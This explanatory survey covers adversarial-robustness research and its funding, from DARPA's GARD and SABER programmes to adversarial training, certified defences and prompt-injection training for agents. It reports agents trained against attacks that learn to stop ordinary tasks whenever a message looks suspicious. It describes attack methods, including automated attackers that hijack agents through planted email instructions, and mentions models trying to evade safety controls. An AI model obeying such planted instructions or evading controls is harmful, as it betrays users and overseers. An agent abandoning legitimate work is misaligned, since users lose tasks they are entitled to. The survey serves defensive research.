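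In December 2021, DARPA released a set of GARD's tools to the public (DARPA, 2021). DARPA's *GARD* credits them to researchers at Two Six Technologies, IBM, MITRE, the University of Chicago and Google Research. The central tool, Armory, lets researchers repeat large evaluations and compare defences on equal terms. The release also included IBM's free Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a dataset called APRICOT for testing physical patches against object detectors, and Google's "test dummies", which are simple examples of common types of defence. Several of the companies that gave away software in this field were therefore also working on a Pentagon programme.

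In 2024 Matt Turek, deputy director of the DARPA office that ran GARD, said the agency had passed some of the tools to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office. The Pentagon had set up that office in 2022 to speed up its adoption of AI, so the office could pass the tools on to the whole department. Turek called the defences state-of-the-art, but even the best available defences may fail often.

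The Pentagon's 2025 budget proposal contained no new money for GARD because the work was finishing. DARPA had planned a 48-month programme, and GARD ended roughly on schedule, so the end of its funding does not reflect a judgement of its results.

### DARPA pays for attacks

DARPA's next programme in this area, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), reversed GARD's rule. The agency asked for proposals in March 2025. SABER pays contractors to develop attacks rather than defences, along with tools for launching the attacks, so that a red team can use them on military vehicles and drones that contain AI.

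DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025) gives the reasoning. Most researchers had demonstrated their attacks with full access to the model and complete control over its input. An enemy on a battlefield must obtain the model or attack without it, and must make the attack work on a moving target in changing light and weather. Laboratory results therefore set an upper bound on how well attacks work, and nobody knew how close real attacks would come to it. The programme's web page, *SABER*, adds that the attacks had not been demonstrated in operational settings and that the risks of battlefield AI "remain largely unknown".

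In 2019 the agency treated the stop sign as a warning of imminent danger. Six years later it was asking whether such attacks would work at all under field conditions. The two positions are compatible, since a weakness can be real and still be hard to exploit, but they lead to different spending, because a funder that is unsure of the danger will pay for tests before it buys defences.

DARPA also noted that the published attacks might make the Pentagon less willing to adopt AI, so a field test could be useful even if most of the attacks failed. The Pentagon had long-established procedures for field-testing the security of its computer networks but none for AI.

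SABER is to last 24 months, with two exercises of nine months each. In the first, the red team tries to slow down a driverless ground vehicle on its way to a destination. In the second, it tries to make helicopter-style drones fail at their missions. The red team gets no passwords or model weights in advance. It may tamper with objects in the field, break into computers or interfere with sensors, but the attack has to work through the AI, so taking over a vehicle's steering directly does not count.

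Each exercise consists of four week-long experiments. The first uses only existing methods and sets the baseline, and the contractors' tools come in for the other three. DARPA scores the red team with a formula:

ARTE = 1 / (θ_P·P + θ_T·T + θ_C·C)

P is the system's performance under attack as a fraction of its normal performance. T and C are the time and money needed to prepare and deliver the attack, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The θs are the weights given to P, T and C in a given exercise. Small values of P, T and C give a high score, so the best attack does a lot of damage quickly and cheaply. DARPA expects the score to be 10% above the baseline in the third month, 20% in the sixth and 40% in the ninth.

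Suppose the weights are equal, at one third each, and the baseline attack cuts a vehicle's speed to 80% of normal, with both time and cost at 0.5. The bracket comes to 0.6 and the score to 1.67. To raise the score by 40%, to 2.33, the red team could cut the vehicle's speed to about 29% of normal for the same time and money, or leave the speed at 80% and roughly halve both the time and the cost. The second route makes sense to a military planner, because a cheaper attack is more likely to happen. But a 40% improvement need not reflect any more damage to the vehicle.

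The public may not see such figures anyway, because DARPA expects some of SABER's work to be secret and requires lead contractors to be American organisations able to handle classified information. GARD, by contrast, gave its tools away. SABER also deals mainly with AI that interprets sensor data rather than the generative models behind chatbots, so it will contribute little to research on jailbreaks or prompt injection.

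The first contracts date from early 2026. BAE Systems, a defence company, received $3,888,370 on 1 February, according to SAM Daily's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026). In May, Kitware (2026), a software company, announced a two-year, $4 million contract. It said it would develop techniques to protect against attacks as well as evaluation tools, which is more than DARPA had asked for in its call. GovContractFinder's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026) lists a $4,699,075 award, also from 1 February, which may be Kitware's contract under a different total. The three announcements add up to $8.6 million if it is and $12.6 million if it is not.

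### Open Philanthropy pays for people

Open Philanthropy funded research on adversarial attacks for a different reason. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, and its programme on advanced AI is mainly concerned with systems much more powerful than an image classifier. Its grant pages typically describe the work as "adversarial robustness as a means to improve AI safety", a connection OpenAI had made in 2017. The usual reasoning is that researchers who cannot make a model reliable on slightly altered photographs have little hope of making a more capable one reliable in situations nobody has planned for.

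Between about 2021 and 2022, Open Philanthropy made at least 15 grants specifically for robustness research, worth a total of $6,406,648. They went to 13 researchers at eight universities, and most ran for three years. The largest, $1,430,000, went to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for Aleksander Madry, whose group had done much to establish adversarial training, according to Open Philanthropy. The University of Tübingen in Germany received slightly more, $1,465,000, through three grants. The largest of these was $590,000 for early-career research by Wieland Brendel, according to Open Philanthropy's grant records.

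Open Philanthropy's published grant terms were much looser than DARPA's calls. They name a researcher and a subject in a sentence or two, with no phases, scoring formulas or compulsory tests. Six of the grants, with about 40% of the money, supported "early-career" research. Open Philanthropy seems to have been trying to build up a field as much as to buy particular results. Madry and three researchers who had already published with him, Ludwig Schmidt, Dimitris Tsipras and Shibani Santurkar, received 44% of the total.

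Some broader grants also paid for robustness work. In December 2019 Jacob Steinhardt of UC Berkeley received $1,111,000 for students to work on robustness, value learning and other areas, according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — AI Safety Research (2019)*. The total of $6.4 million excludes this grant because it is unclear how much of it went to robustness. Open Philanthropy has put its whole programme on risks from advanced AI at more than 320 grants and $450 million, and the 15 robustness grants come to about 1.4% of that amount.

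In 2025 Open Philanthropy asked for new proposals on a larger scale. It expected to spend roughly $40 million over five months, and more if the applications were good enough, according to its *A Call for AI Safety Research*. Applicants could begin with a 300-word statement. The call covered 21 research areas in five categories and listed adversarial machine learning first.

The adversarial category contained five areas, which show how far the subject had moved since 2021:

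- jailbreaks, together with cases in which a model misbehaves although nobody meant it to
- control evaluations, which test whether safeguards hold even if the model itself tries to get round them
- backdoors, which are hidden triggers planted during training, and other stress tests of a model's alignment
- alternatives to adversarial training
- robust unlearning, which means removing knowledge from a model so that nobody can easily restore it

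Open Philanthropy (2025) starred the topics it was "especially eager" to fund, including all of these except unlearning. Its list does not include small changes to images. In two of the areas, the adversary may be the model itself, a possibility that none of the threat models from the spam-filter years allowed for.

Open Philanthropy's largest robustness grant had gone to one of the leading developers of adversarial training, yet the funder later requested alternatives to the method. The request suggests that by 2025 Open Philanthropy doubted that more adversarial training would be enough for language models, though not that it thought the method useless.

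If the money had been split evenly across the 21 areas, the five adversarial ones would have received about $9.5 million, roughly 50% more than all 15 earlier grants combined. Their actual share could be higher, given the stars, or much lower, since it depended on who applied.

### What the awards add up to

The table lists the main awards. Amounts in one cell follow the order of the names.

| Funder | Recipient | Amount | Years | Aim |
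|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSF | Center for Trustworthy Machine Learning | $9,979,647 | 2018, five years | Understand and reduce the risks of machine learning |
| DARPA | GARD, all teams | $6.1m for 2019; requests of $17.2m for 2020 and $10m for 2024 | 2019–2024 | General defences and a testbed |
| DARPA | Georgia Tech (part of GARD) | $1.3m | 2020, four years | Protect object detectors |
| DARPA | BAE Systems (SABER) | $3,888,370 | From 2026 | Attack battlefield AI in tests |
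| DARPA | Kitware (SABER) | $4m | 2026, two years | Evaluation software and field tests |
| DARPA | Further SABER award, possibly Kitware's | $4,699,075 | From 2026 | Attack battlefield AI in tests |
| Open Philanthropy | MIT (Madry) | $1,430,000 | Three years | Adversarial robustness |
| Open Philanthropy | Tübingen (Brendel, Bethge, Hein) | $590,000; $575,000; $300,000 | Three years for Brendel and Hein | Adversarial robustness |
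| Open Philanthropy | UC Berkeley (Wagner, Song, Raghunathan) | $330,000; $330,000; $87,829 | Three years for Wagner and Song | Adversarial robustness |
| Open Philanthropy | University of Washington (Schmidt) | $730,000 | Three years | Adversarial robustness |
| Open Philanthropy | Carnegie Mellon (Raghunathan, Kolter) | $343,235; $330,000 | Three years each | Adversarial examples; robustness |
| Open Philanthropy | Stanford (Tsipras, Santurkar) | $330,792 each | Three years each | Adversarial robustness |
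| Open Philanthropy | UC Santa Cruz (Xie, two grants) | $265,000; $114,000 | From January 2021 | Adversarial robustness |
| Open Philanthropy | University of Southern California (Jia) | $320,000 | 2021, three years | Robustness to attacks and to unfamiliar data |

Georgia Tech's funding is part of GARD's. If the unnamed SABER award is Kitware's, the awards total about $58 million. This is a minimum, because it includes only three of GARD's six years and none of the $40 million funding call.

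The total above is also small compared with the amount of research. At a guess of $20,000 a paper, which would not pay a doctoral student for a year, the 11,000 papers in NIST's count cost $220 million, nearly four times that total. Most of the funding must have come from sources not labelled "adversarial", such as university salaries, general science grants and company payrolls.

Governments outside the United States pay for some of the research. The European Union funds ELSA, a research network for secure and safe AI. Britain funds work on AI security through its AI Security Institute and ARIA, its agency for high-risk research.

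Company spending is the largest unknown. AI companies do not normally report what they spend on resisting attacks, and they might struggle to work it out. Training a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests defends it against jailbreaks but is also ordinary product work, so the cost of the engineers and computers involved is hard to divide between the two. The prices that security companies paid for AI start-ups would not help much, because a buyer pays for customers and staff as well as research. Companies could easily have spent many times what the public funders did without any public record showing it.

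## The case for training models to resist attacks

Supporters of adversarial training, or training a model on attacks against it, think a model can learn robustness much as it learns to tell cats from dogs. In their view, an ordinary classifier misreads altered pictures because its training never penalised it for doing so. Penalising those mistakes should make the model more robust, and it should keep improving as developers add stronger attacks, more data and more computing power. Supporters argue that data and computing power have driven most other progress in machine learning, so they would find it strange if robustness were an exception.

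### Training on the worst case

Ordinary training looks for weights that make a model's loss small on average. Adversarial training looks for weights that keep the loss small even after an attacker has altered every example in the most damaging way allowed:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

In the formula, x is a picture with the correct label y, and f_θ is the model with weights θ. The attacker adds to x the change δ, no larger than the budget ε, that makes the loss L as large as possible. E is the average of this maximized loss over all pictures, and the developer adjusts θ to make that average as small as possible.

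In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Mądry, Makelov and colleagues argued that most earlier attacks and defences tried to solve one half of this problem. The formula also gives developers a clear target, because if the loss stays small for every permitted change, no permitted attack can succeed.

Nobody can try every permitted change to a picture, so developers search for a harmful one with projected gradient descent, an attack that repeats small steps. Mądry and colleagues used a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 photographs, so a colour value of 120 can end up anywhere from 112 to 128. The search starts at a random point in that range, say 123. The program uses backpropagation to work out whether raising or lowering the value would increase the model's error. If raising it would, the program adds 2. It also moves every other value in the picture by 2 in whichever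 direction increases the error, then recalculates all the directions. Two more upward steps would take the value to 129, so the program pulls it back to 128. After seven steps, the program trains the model on the altered picture with the correct label, adjusting the weights in the usual way.

Each step needs its own pass of backpropagation, so the method takes a lot of computation. Ten steps are now common, and Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, put the computation for such a training iteration at nine times that of an ordinary one.

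Training against a one-step attack would take much less computation, but Mądry and colleagues found that it worked poorly when the attack could make large changes to the pictures. The network learned to handle the narrow range of pictures that the one-step attack produces, but it did badly on ordinary pictures and had no resistance to the multi-step attack.

The multi-step search could also miss the worst change. To test this, the team took a few pictures and started the search from 100,000 random points around each. The searches ended at many different altered pictures, but all were about equally bad for the model. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attacker relying on gradients would do much better. The experiment is good evidence but not proof, since there could still be a rare and much worse change that the searches missed.

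Network size also mattered. Small networks that could learn from ordinary pictures learned nothing from attacked ones and gave the same answer every time. A robust classifier has to keep its boundary outside a whole region around each picture, which takes a more complicated boundary than separating the pictures alone. For CIFAR-10, the team made its network ten times wider.

On handwritten digits, where attacks could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, the network trained to resist attacks got 98.8% of clean digits right and 89.3% under the strongest attack tested. An ordinary network got only 6.4% right even under the one-step attack. On the photographs in CIFAR-10, a network trained the same way got 87.3% of clean images right, 56.1% under the one-step attack, 50.0% under seven steps and 45.8% under twenty. Mądry and colleagues called the CIFAR-10 result "still far from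 satisfactory", but thought that larger networks would improve it. They published their models for others to attack.

### Thirty points in seven years

The same test, CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, became the field's standard. RobustBench, a public leaderboard that opened in 2020, tests every model with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. Developers therefore can't make a defence look stronger by choosing a weak attack, although a fixed test is still less demanding than an adaptive one.

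| Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 94.78% | 0.00% |
| Mądry and colleagues' method (2017) | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Best without extra data, late 2020 | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| Best with extra data, late 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues (2024) | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| MeanSparse (2024) | 93.6% | 75.28% |

The two leading models of 2020 used the same network design, but one also trained on images from outside the standard training set. The extra images raised its robust accuracy by almost nine points and its clean accuracy by nearly six. Theorists had already argued that robust learning needs more examples than ordinary learning. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, and developers ran out of similar real ones, so they turned to image generators. By 2023 some were training on as many as 50 million synthetic images.

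Bartoldson and colleagues, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, wanted to know how far this could go. They trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on up to 100 million synthetic images each. They also varied the quality of the images by using seven different generators. They then fitted formulas to the results. With perfect synthetic images, one of them becomes

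L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training images. The constants A, B, α, β and E come from the training runs. The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the data grows, so a developer with a fixed budget can work out the best balance between them. E does not shrink at all.

The formulas showed that the previous record holder had used too large a network and too little data. A network less than a third of its size, trained with the same amount of computation, beat it by about one percentage point. A larger run, on 500 million samples, reached 73.71%. Another model, trained only on synthetic images, reached 71.7%, also above the old record.

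Because of the term E, the formulas predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90% however much computation is used. Reaching that level would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end AI chips. That is hundreds of millions of times the computation used in the record run. Bartoldson and colleagues concluded that larger training runs alone would not solve the problem and that better algorithms and network designs were needed.

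They also tested whether people would do better. Three members of the team and GPT-4 looked at the 2,629 attacked test images that had fooled the record model. People got about 64% of them right on average. Assuming they would have got all the others right, their overall score would be 90.46%, very close to the predicted ceiling. The attack had made some images unrecognisable and made others look convincingly like something else, such as a horse that now looked like another animal to everyone. The team judged 727 of the images invalid for these reasons. Without them, the model scored 79.49% and people 96.46%.

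About 7 percentage points of the model's error rate on this test probably came from the test itself. The rest were the model's own mistakes, on about one valid picture in five. The human figure is rough because it comes from three raters, all of whom worked on the project. It also favors people, because the attacks were designed to fool the network, not the raters.

*MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) holds the current record and needed no further adversarial training. It added a simple filter to Bartoldson's finished model before each activation function (the step that decides how strongly each internal signal passes on). The filter replaces any signal close to its usual value with that value, because small variations carry little information about the picture but attackers can exploit them. This raised robust accuracy to 75.28% and barely changed clean accuracy. On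 ImageNet, the filter raised the best score from 59.56% to 62.12%, with a budget of 4/255.

MeanSparse still led the leaderboard in July 2026, when *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared all 186 listed models with ordinary ones. The record had stood for two years, a long time in machine learning. This could mean that the method is close to its limit, as the scaling formulas suggest, or that researchers have moved on to language models.

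### The price in ordinary accuracy

Practitioners have long complained that robust models are less accurate on clean images, and Bunzel's figures support them. The 98 robust models for the standard CIFAR-10 test averaged 87.49% on clean images, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary classifier. Much of that gap comes from robust models using older network designs, so Bunzel also compared each model with an ordinary network of the same or a similar design. The average gap was then 7.59 points on CIFAR-10 and 8.52 points on ImageNet. Across the leaderboard's four tests, Bunzel found only two robust models that beat their ordinary counterparts, each by less than half a point.

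Advocates can answer that the gap has been closing because data and computation raised clean accuracy along with robustness. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 models average 93.65% on clean images, about six points above the average for the whole group. Data and computation seem to help on larger photographs too. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) describes an ImageNet model with about a billion parameters, trained on about 5 billion examples, that reached 71% robust and 83.9% clean accuracy.

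This answer is only partly convincing. The most robust CIFAR-10 model still misclassifies 6.4% of unaltered pictures, about thirteen times as many as the best ordinary model. That loss of accuracy is probably worth accepting only for a company whose customers are actively trying to fool its classifier. Theorists have proved that robustness must reduce accuracy in some simple constructed problems, but it isn't clear that the same is true for photographs.

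### Attacks nobody trained on

A model trained on one kind of change may resist only that kind. Mądry's digit classifier was trained for changes of up to 0.3, and its accuracy fell sharply just past that limit. *Auto-ART* (2026) tests ten models from the leaderboard with changes measured in several ways, and argues that using a single measure hides the models' worst failures.

Defenders of adversarial training don't find this very troubling for images. The developer chooses which changes to an image the inner half of the formula allows, and can allow more of them, though this takes more computing time. When someone discovers a new weakness, developers can add examples of it to the training data for later models.

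The reply is much weaker for chatbots. Jailbreaks have no perturbation budget, so the inner half of the formula has no limits to search within. Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI compared the result to a game of "whack-a-mole", in which developers train on the attacks they know about and attackers find new ones. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) notes that larger language models are not consistently more robust, although larger image classifiers generally are.

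Still, training on known attacks does stop those attacks. *PISmith* (2026) describes tests on GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model with built-in defences against prompt injection. Every pre-written attack failed, but an attacker program that learned from its own successes and failures reached a success rate of 0.95.

One way to train a model against attacks that nobody has thought of is to alter its internal numbers instead of the words it reads. A language model first turns each token into a long list of numbers, which can be changed by tiny amounts, as pixel values can. Since about 2024, several research groups have used gradients to find the most damaging small change to these numbers and have trained the model to behave properly despite it. The inner half of the formula, which searches for the worst attack, then works much as it does for images. The attacker in training is also stronger than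 a real user, who can only type words.

Zaremba and colleagues let an attacker set some of a reasoning model's internal numbers directly. When the attacker controlled enough of them, with no limit on their size, the attack succeeded almost every time. However, a small change in these numbers does not necessarily correspond to anything a person would write. A cleverly reworded request can also end up far from the original request in the model's internal space, and training on small changes does not necessarily protect against it.

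### Letting the model think for longer

Zaremba and colleagues proposed using the computation when the model answers instead of when it trains. They tested o1-preview and o1-mini, two OpenAI models that write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and varied how long the models reasoned. They did no adversarial training for the tasks they tested, and in the text tests they did not tell the models what kind of attack to expect.

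In one set of tests the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore everything inside a marked passage, where the attacker could write freely. The attacker tried to make the model give a particular wrong answer, such as 42 or the correct answer plus one. Some attackers filled the passage with many examples that gave the wrong answer. Longer passages made the attack more successful, but for any given length the success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. In another test the model had to answer a question from a web page containing planted instructions, and longer reasoning reduced the attack's success rate to zero in most settings.

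Forty human testers also attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning, without knowing which level they faced. They needed 11.0 attempts on average to break it at the lowest level and 22.6 at the highest. Of the attacks that had worked at other levels, 36% also worked at the lowest level and 19% at the highest. More reasoning made the model meaningfully harder to break, but a determined person still broke it in an afternoon.

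The approach avoids both of the usual objections. It is not tied to particular attacks, and longer reasoning generally makes a model better at its ordinary work, whereas adversarial training tends to make it worse. But it has weak points of its own:

- Reasoning did little against an attacker program that kept rewording dangerous requests. It got what it wanted within a few attempts at every level. Zaremba and colleagues blame the test, because the reworded requests often dropped the harmful purpose and answering them may not have broken any rule. That is plausible, but deciding which reworded requests are still dangerous is a large part of what a chatbot's defences have to do.
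- An attacker can try to make the model think less. One prompt of this kind worked much better on o1-mini than on o1-preview. The developer can at least watch for answers with suspiciously little reasoning behind them.
- Visible reasoning may help the attacker. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found that smaller open models also became more robust with longer reasoning. When the intermediate steps were open to the attacker, however, longer reasoning consistently made them less robust.

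Training and reasoning may work best together. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that extra reasoning adds more robustness to models that are already robust. A model can use reasoning to resist an attack only if it recognises some of the input, so light training on attacked data makes the extra reasoning more useful.

### More attacks, weaker agents

Developers now apply adversarial training to agents, language models that can send emails, search files and make payments. Agents face a harder problem than chatbots do with jailbreaks. A chatbot can refuse the request, but an agent reading an email with a planted instruction has to ignore the instruction and still use the rest of the email to do its job.

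Nobody can write thousands of good attacks by hand, so developers train a second language model to write them, rewarding it whenever the agent obeys a planted instruction. They keep every attack that works and retrain the agent on the collection. An attacker that finds more successful attacks would seem to produce a safer agent.

*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) compared two published automated attackers, RL-Hammer and PISmith, on 560 practice tasks. Against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, PISmith succeeded at least once on 68.75% of the tasks and collected 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and collected 4,282. The team then retrained copies of the model on each collection by reinforcement learning, rewarding the model when it finished the user's task without obeying the planted instruction. They tested the retrained copies with three unfamiliar attacks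 on 40 new tasks.

The copy trained on the larger collection did worse. At worst, 47.5% of its tasks were hijacked, compared with 27.5% for the other copy. Larger collections also gave worse results in two of the three other comparisons, which used a second model or a different training method.

These numbers are small. The largest gap is 19 tasks against 11, and the other three comparisons each differ by only one or two tasks. The 40 tasks were also unusually hard. According to *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands of times* (Zorz, 2026), the team chose them because simple attacks had already worked on them against the unprotected Qwen3-4B. Both copies of that model had therefore probably improved on the original, and the one trained on more attacks had improved less.

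He and colleagues think repetition is a likely cause, though not the only one. An attacker rewarded only for success gains nothing by looking for a second trick once it has found one that works. It might learn that agents can be fooled into treating the user's task as already finished, and then use that trick on every task. Both tools have a mechanism to encourage variety, but it measures differences in wording. RL-Hammer's developers had reported that their tool satisfied it by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. An agent trained on thousands of such attacks has therefore seen only a few distinct ideas.

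The team tested this explanation by having a language model describe how each successful attack worked, then condensing the descriptions into a short list of basic strategies. If a tool kept producing new kinds of attack, its list should explain unfamiliar attacks better as its collection of attacks grew. On a scale from 0 to 1, RL-Hammer's list levelled off at about 0.20 for Qwen3-4B, and PISmith's stagnated or got slightly worse after the early rounds. Another language model did the scoring, so the exact figures deserve some caution.

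He and colleagues then built an attacker that earns an extra reward for new ideas:

extra reward = success × (1 − how well the known strategies explain the attack)

Success is 1 or 0, so a failed attack scores 0 however original it is. A successful attack scores 1 minus the degree to which the list explains it, so an attack explained at 0.9 scores 0.1 and one explained at 0.2 scores 0.8. The team rebuilds the list regularly, so a new idea soon stops scoring well.

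This attacker found 8,299 working attacks against Qwen3-4B, more than either of the others, and the agents trained on them were the most robust in all four comparisons. With reinforcement learning, the worst result for Qwen3-4B fell to 20.0%. With supervised training, in which the agent learns to copy what it would have done if the email had been clean, it fell to 2.5%, or one task in 40. The study is therefore hardly an argument against training on attacks, since a large collection worked best as long as it was also varied. Supporters of training on better attacks would have predicted roughly this result.

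After training with the supervised method on PISmith's attacks, the second model, Llama-3.1-8B, finished only 16.49% of ordinary tasks, down from 40.21%. Agents can learn to stop work whenever a message looks suspicious, which blocks the attack but leaves the user's task unfinished. He and colleagues therefore trained their final agents to check, before each action, whether the latest material contains an attempt to redirect them and whether the action serves what the user asked for. They also scored the agent's output word by word, giving credit to a word if the model was more likely to write it after a warning to ignore the planted instruction than after an order to obey it. With this training, Llama-3.1-8B finished 41.24% of ordinary tasks and Qwen3-4B finished 64.95%, both slightly better than before any training.

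The team compared these agents with others on the same 40 tasks, using two programs that rewrote an injection up to about 250 times per task. One explores a branching tree of rewrites and drops the unpromising branches. The other keeps a varied set of rewrites and generates new ones from them.

| Model and defence | Hijacked by tree search | Hijacked by population search |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, no defence | 7.5% | 17.5% |
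| Llama-3.1-8B, Meta-SecAlign | 2.5% | 12.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, PIPETTE | 0% | 2.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, no defence | 40% | 70% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, SecOPD | 15% | 30% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, PIPETTE | 2.5% | 5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, built-in training only | 50% | 92.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, PIPETTE | 5% | 10% |

Meta-SecAlign and SecOPD are earlier defences that also work by training. GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, was already trained to put its developer's and user's instructions above those in other text, but the population search still hijacked it on 37 of the 40 tasks. PIPETTE's training reduced that to four. When protected, the larger Qwen model finished 87.5% to 90% of user tasks during the attacks, compared with 97.5% without any defence.

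These are the best results for trained agents in the comparison, but the attackers were at a disadvantage. Both attack programs ran on a small model with 4 billion parameters. Their standard instructions did not describe how PIPETTE works, so the attacks were not adaptive by the strict definition. Someone who knew about the two checks could write injections designed to pass them, and trained defences have failed that kind of test before.

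## The case for mathematical guarantees

A test can show that a model resists the attacks tried so far, but a better attack may later succeed. Supporters of mathematical guarantees think this is a weakness of every defence that rests on testing, including adversarial training. They want a proof that no attack of a stated kind can work, however the attacker finds it.

*Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope* (Wong and Kolter, 2017) argued for mathematical guarantees after other defences had failed. Attackers had defeated defensive distillation, and researchers had broken many of the defences in papers at a recent leading conference before its review period ended. If being fooled even once does serious harm, attackers win by default when defences are repeatedly proposed and broken.

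Researchers call such a proof a certificate. It covers one model, one input and one size of change. A model's *certified accuracy* is the share of test inputs that it gets right and that have a certificate of a given size. A model may be robust on an input without anyone being able to prove it, so a missing certificate doesn't mean that an attack exists.

### Bounding every possible output

Adversarial training searches for the worst permitted change to an input but may miss it. *Verification* instead calculates limits on what the network can output under any permitted change. If the answer is right even at the worst of those limits, no attack using a permitted change can succeed.

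A tiny network shows how this works. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two hidden units of a common type, the ReLU, which passes on a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into zero:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

y = h₁ − h₂ − 1

The network answers "cat" if y is positive and "dog" if not. For the input (3, 2), h₁ is 5, h₂ is 1 and y is 3, so the answer is "cat". If an attacker may change each number in the input by up to 1, x₁ can be anything from 2 to 4 and x₂ anything from 1 to 3.

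The simplest method, *interval bounds*, calculates a lower and upper bound for each value in the network, one step at a time. The sum x₁ + x₂ lies between 3 and 7, and so does h₁. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 3, so h₂ lies between 0 and 3. The lower bound on y is 3 − 3 − 1 = −1, which is negative, so the method can't rule out "dog".

That worst case is impossible, however, because h₁ can be 3 only if x₁ is 2, and h₂ can be 3 only if x₁ is 4. Interval bounds don't account for both units depending on the same inputs.

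*Linear relaxation* keeps track of it by writing the limits as formulas in x₁ and x₂. The input to h₁ is always positive here, so h₁ is exactly x₁ + x₂. The other unit has a bend at zero, and the method replaces the bend with a straight line joining its two extremes, from 0 when x₁ − x₂ is −1 to 3 when x₁ − x₂ is 3. The true value of h₂ never rises above that line, so

y ≥ x₁ + x₂ − 0.75(x₁ − x₂ + 1) − 1 = 0.25x₁ + 1.75x₂ − 1.75

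The right-hand side is smallest when x₁ is 2 and x₂ is 1, where it equals 0.5. That is positive, so no permitted change can turn "cat" into "dog".

The true minimum of y is 1, so the bound is still a little loose. If the network subtracted 1.75 at the end instead of 1, the true minimum would be 0.25 but the linear bound would be −0.25, and the method would fail to certify an answer that no attacker could change. Exact methods avoid this by splitting each bend into two cases, here x₁ ≥ x₂ and x₁ < x₂, and solving each one. But the number of combinations doubles with each undecided unit, so 50 of them give more than a quadrillion.

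Even the linear version is slow to solve for a large network. Wong and Kolter showed that a single backward pass through a slightly modified network gives a valid bound, which was fast enough that they could train networks to improve the bound itself. Their digit classifier had an error rate of at most 5.8% under any attack that changed each pixel by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Another option is to build the network so that the limit is easy to calculate. If no layer can lengthen a change that passes through it, the network's score can't change by more than the input does. A picture whose score is 0.5 above the boundary is then safe from any change shorter than 0.5. Researchers call such networks 1-Lipschitz. The restriction has to be strict because any lengthening multiplies from layer to layer. If each of ten layers might double a change, the calculated limit for the whole network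 is a factor of 1,024.

Verification now has an annual contest that runs competing tools on hardware of equal cost. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists eight teams in the 2025 contest.

### Voting over noisy copies

*Randomized smoothing* uses only the network's outputs. The defender adds different random noise to many copies of a picture, classifies them all and takes the most common answer. Other researchers had proposed the idea and proved weaker guarantees for it. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved the strongest guarantee possible without more information about the classifier.

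Suppose a classifier answers "cat" for 90% of the noisy copies. An attacker who shifts the picture slightly also shifts the cloud of noisy copies, but the old and new clouds mostly overlap, which limits how many votes can change. Cohen and colleagues showed that the classifier that would lose the most "cat" votes has a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's push, and they calculated exactly how many it would lose. Any other classifier that starts at 90% loses no more than that.

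The result is a radius within which the majority answer can't change:

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Here σ is the strength of the noise, pA is the share of votes for the most common answer and pB is the share for the runner-up. Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on the bell curve. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28, because 90% of the area under the curve lies to the left of the point 1.28 standard deviations above its middle. R is an ordinary geometric distance, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each colour value, with colours on a scale from 0 to 1.

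If σ is 0.5, pA is 0.9 and pB is 0.1, then R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.64. A push of length 0.3 would leave "cat" with at least 75% of the votes, and one of length 0.64 could reduce its share to 50%.

An attacker could use all of that 0.64 to change one colour value by 163 of its 255 steps. Spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a 224-by-224-pixel colour image, it would change each by 0.42 of a step, which is less than an ordinary image file can record. The noise is far larger, moving a typical value by about 100 steps, but its random changes mostly cancel out, unlike an attacker's.

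Nobody can calculate pA exactly for a neural network, so the defender estimates it from a sample. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to guess the most common answer and 100,000 more to find a safe lower limit for its share. Their procedure had at most a 0.1% chance of certifying a radius that was too large. An attacker can make the system decline to answer by pushing a close vote towards a tie.

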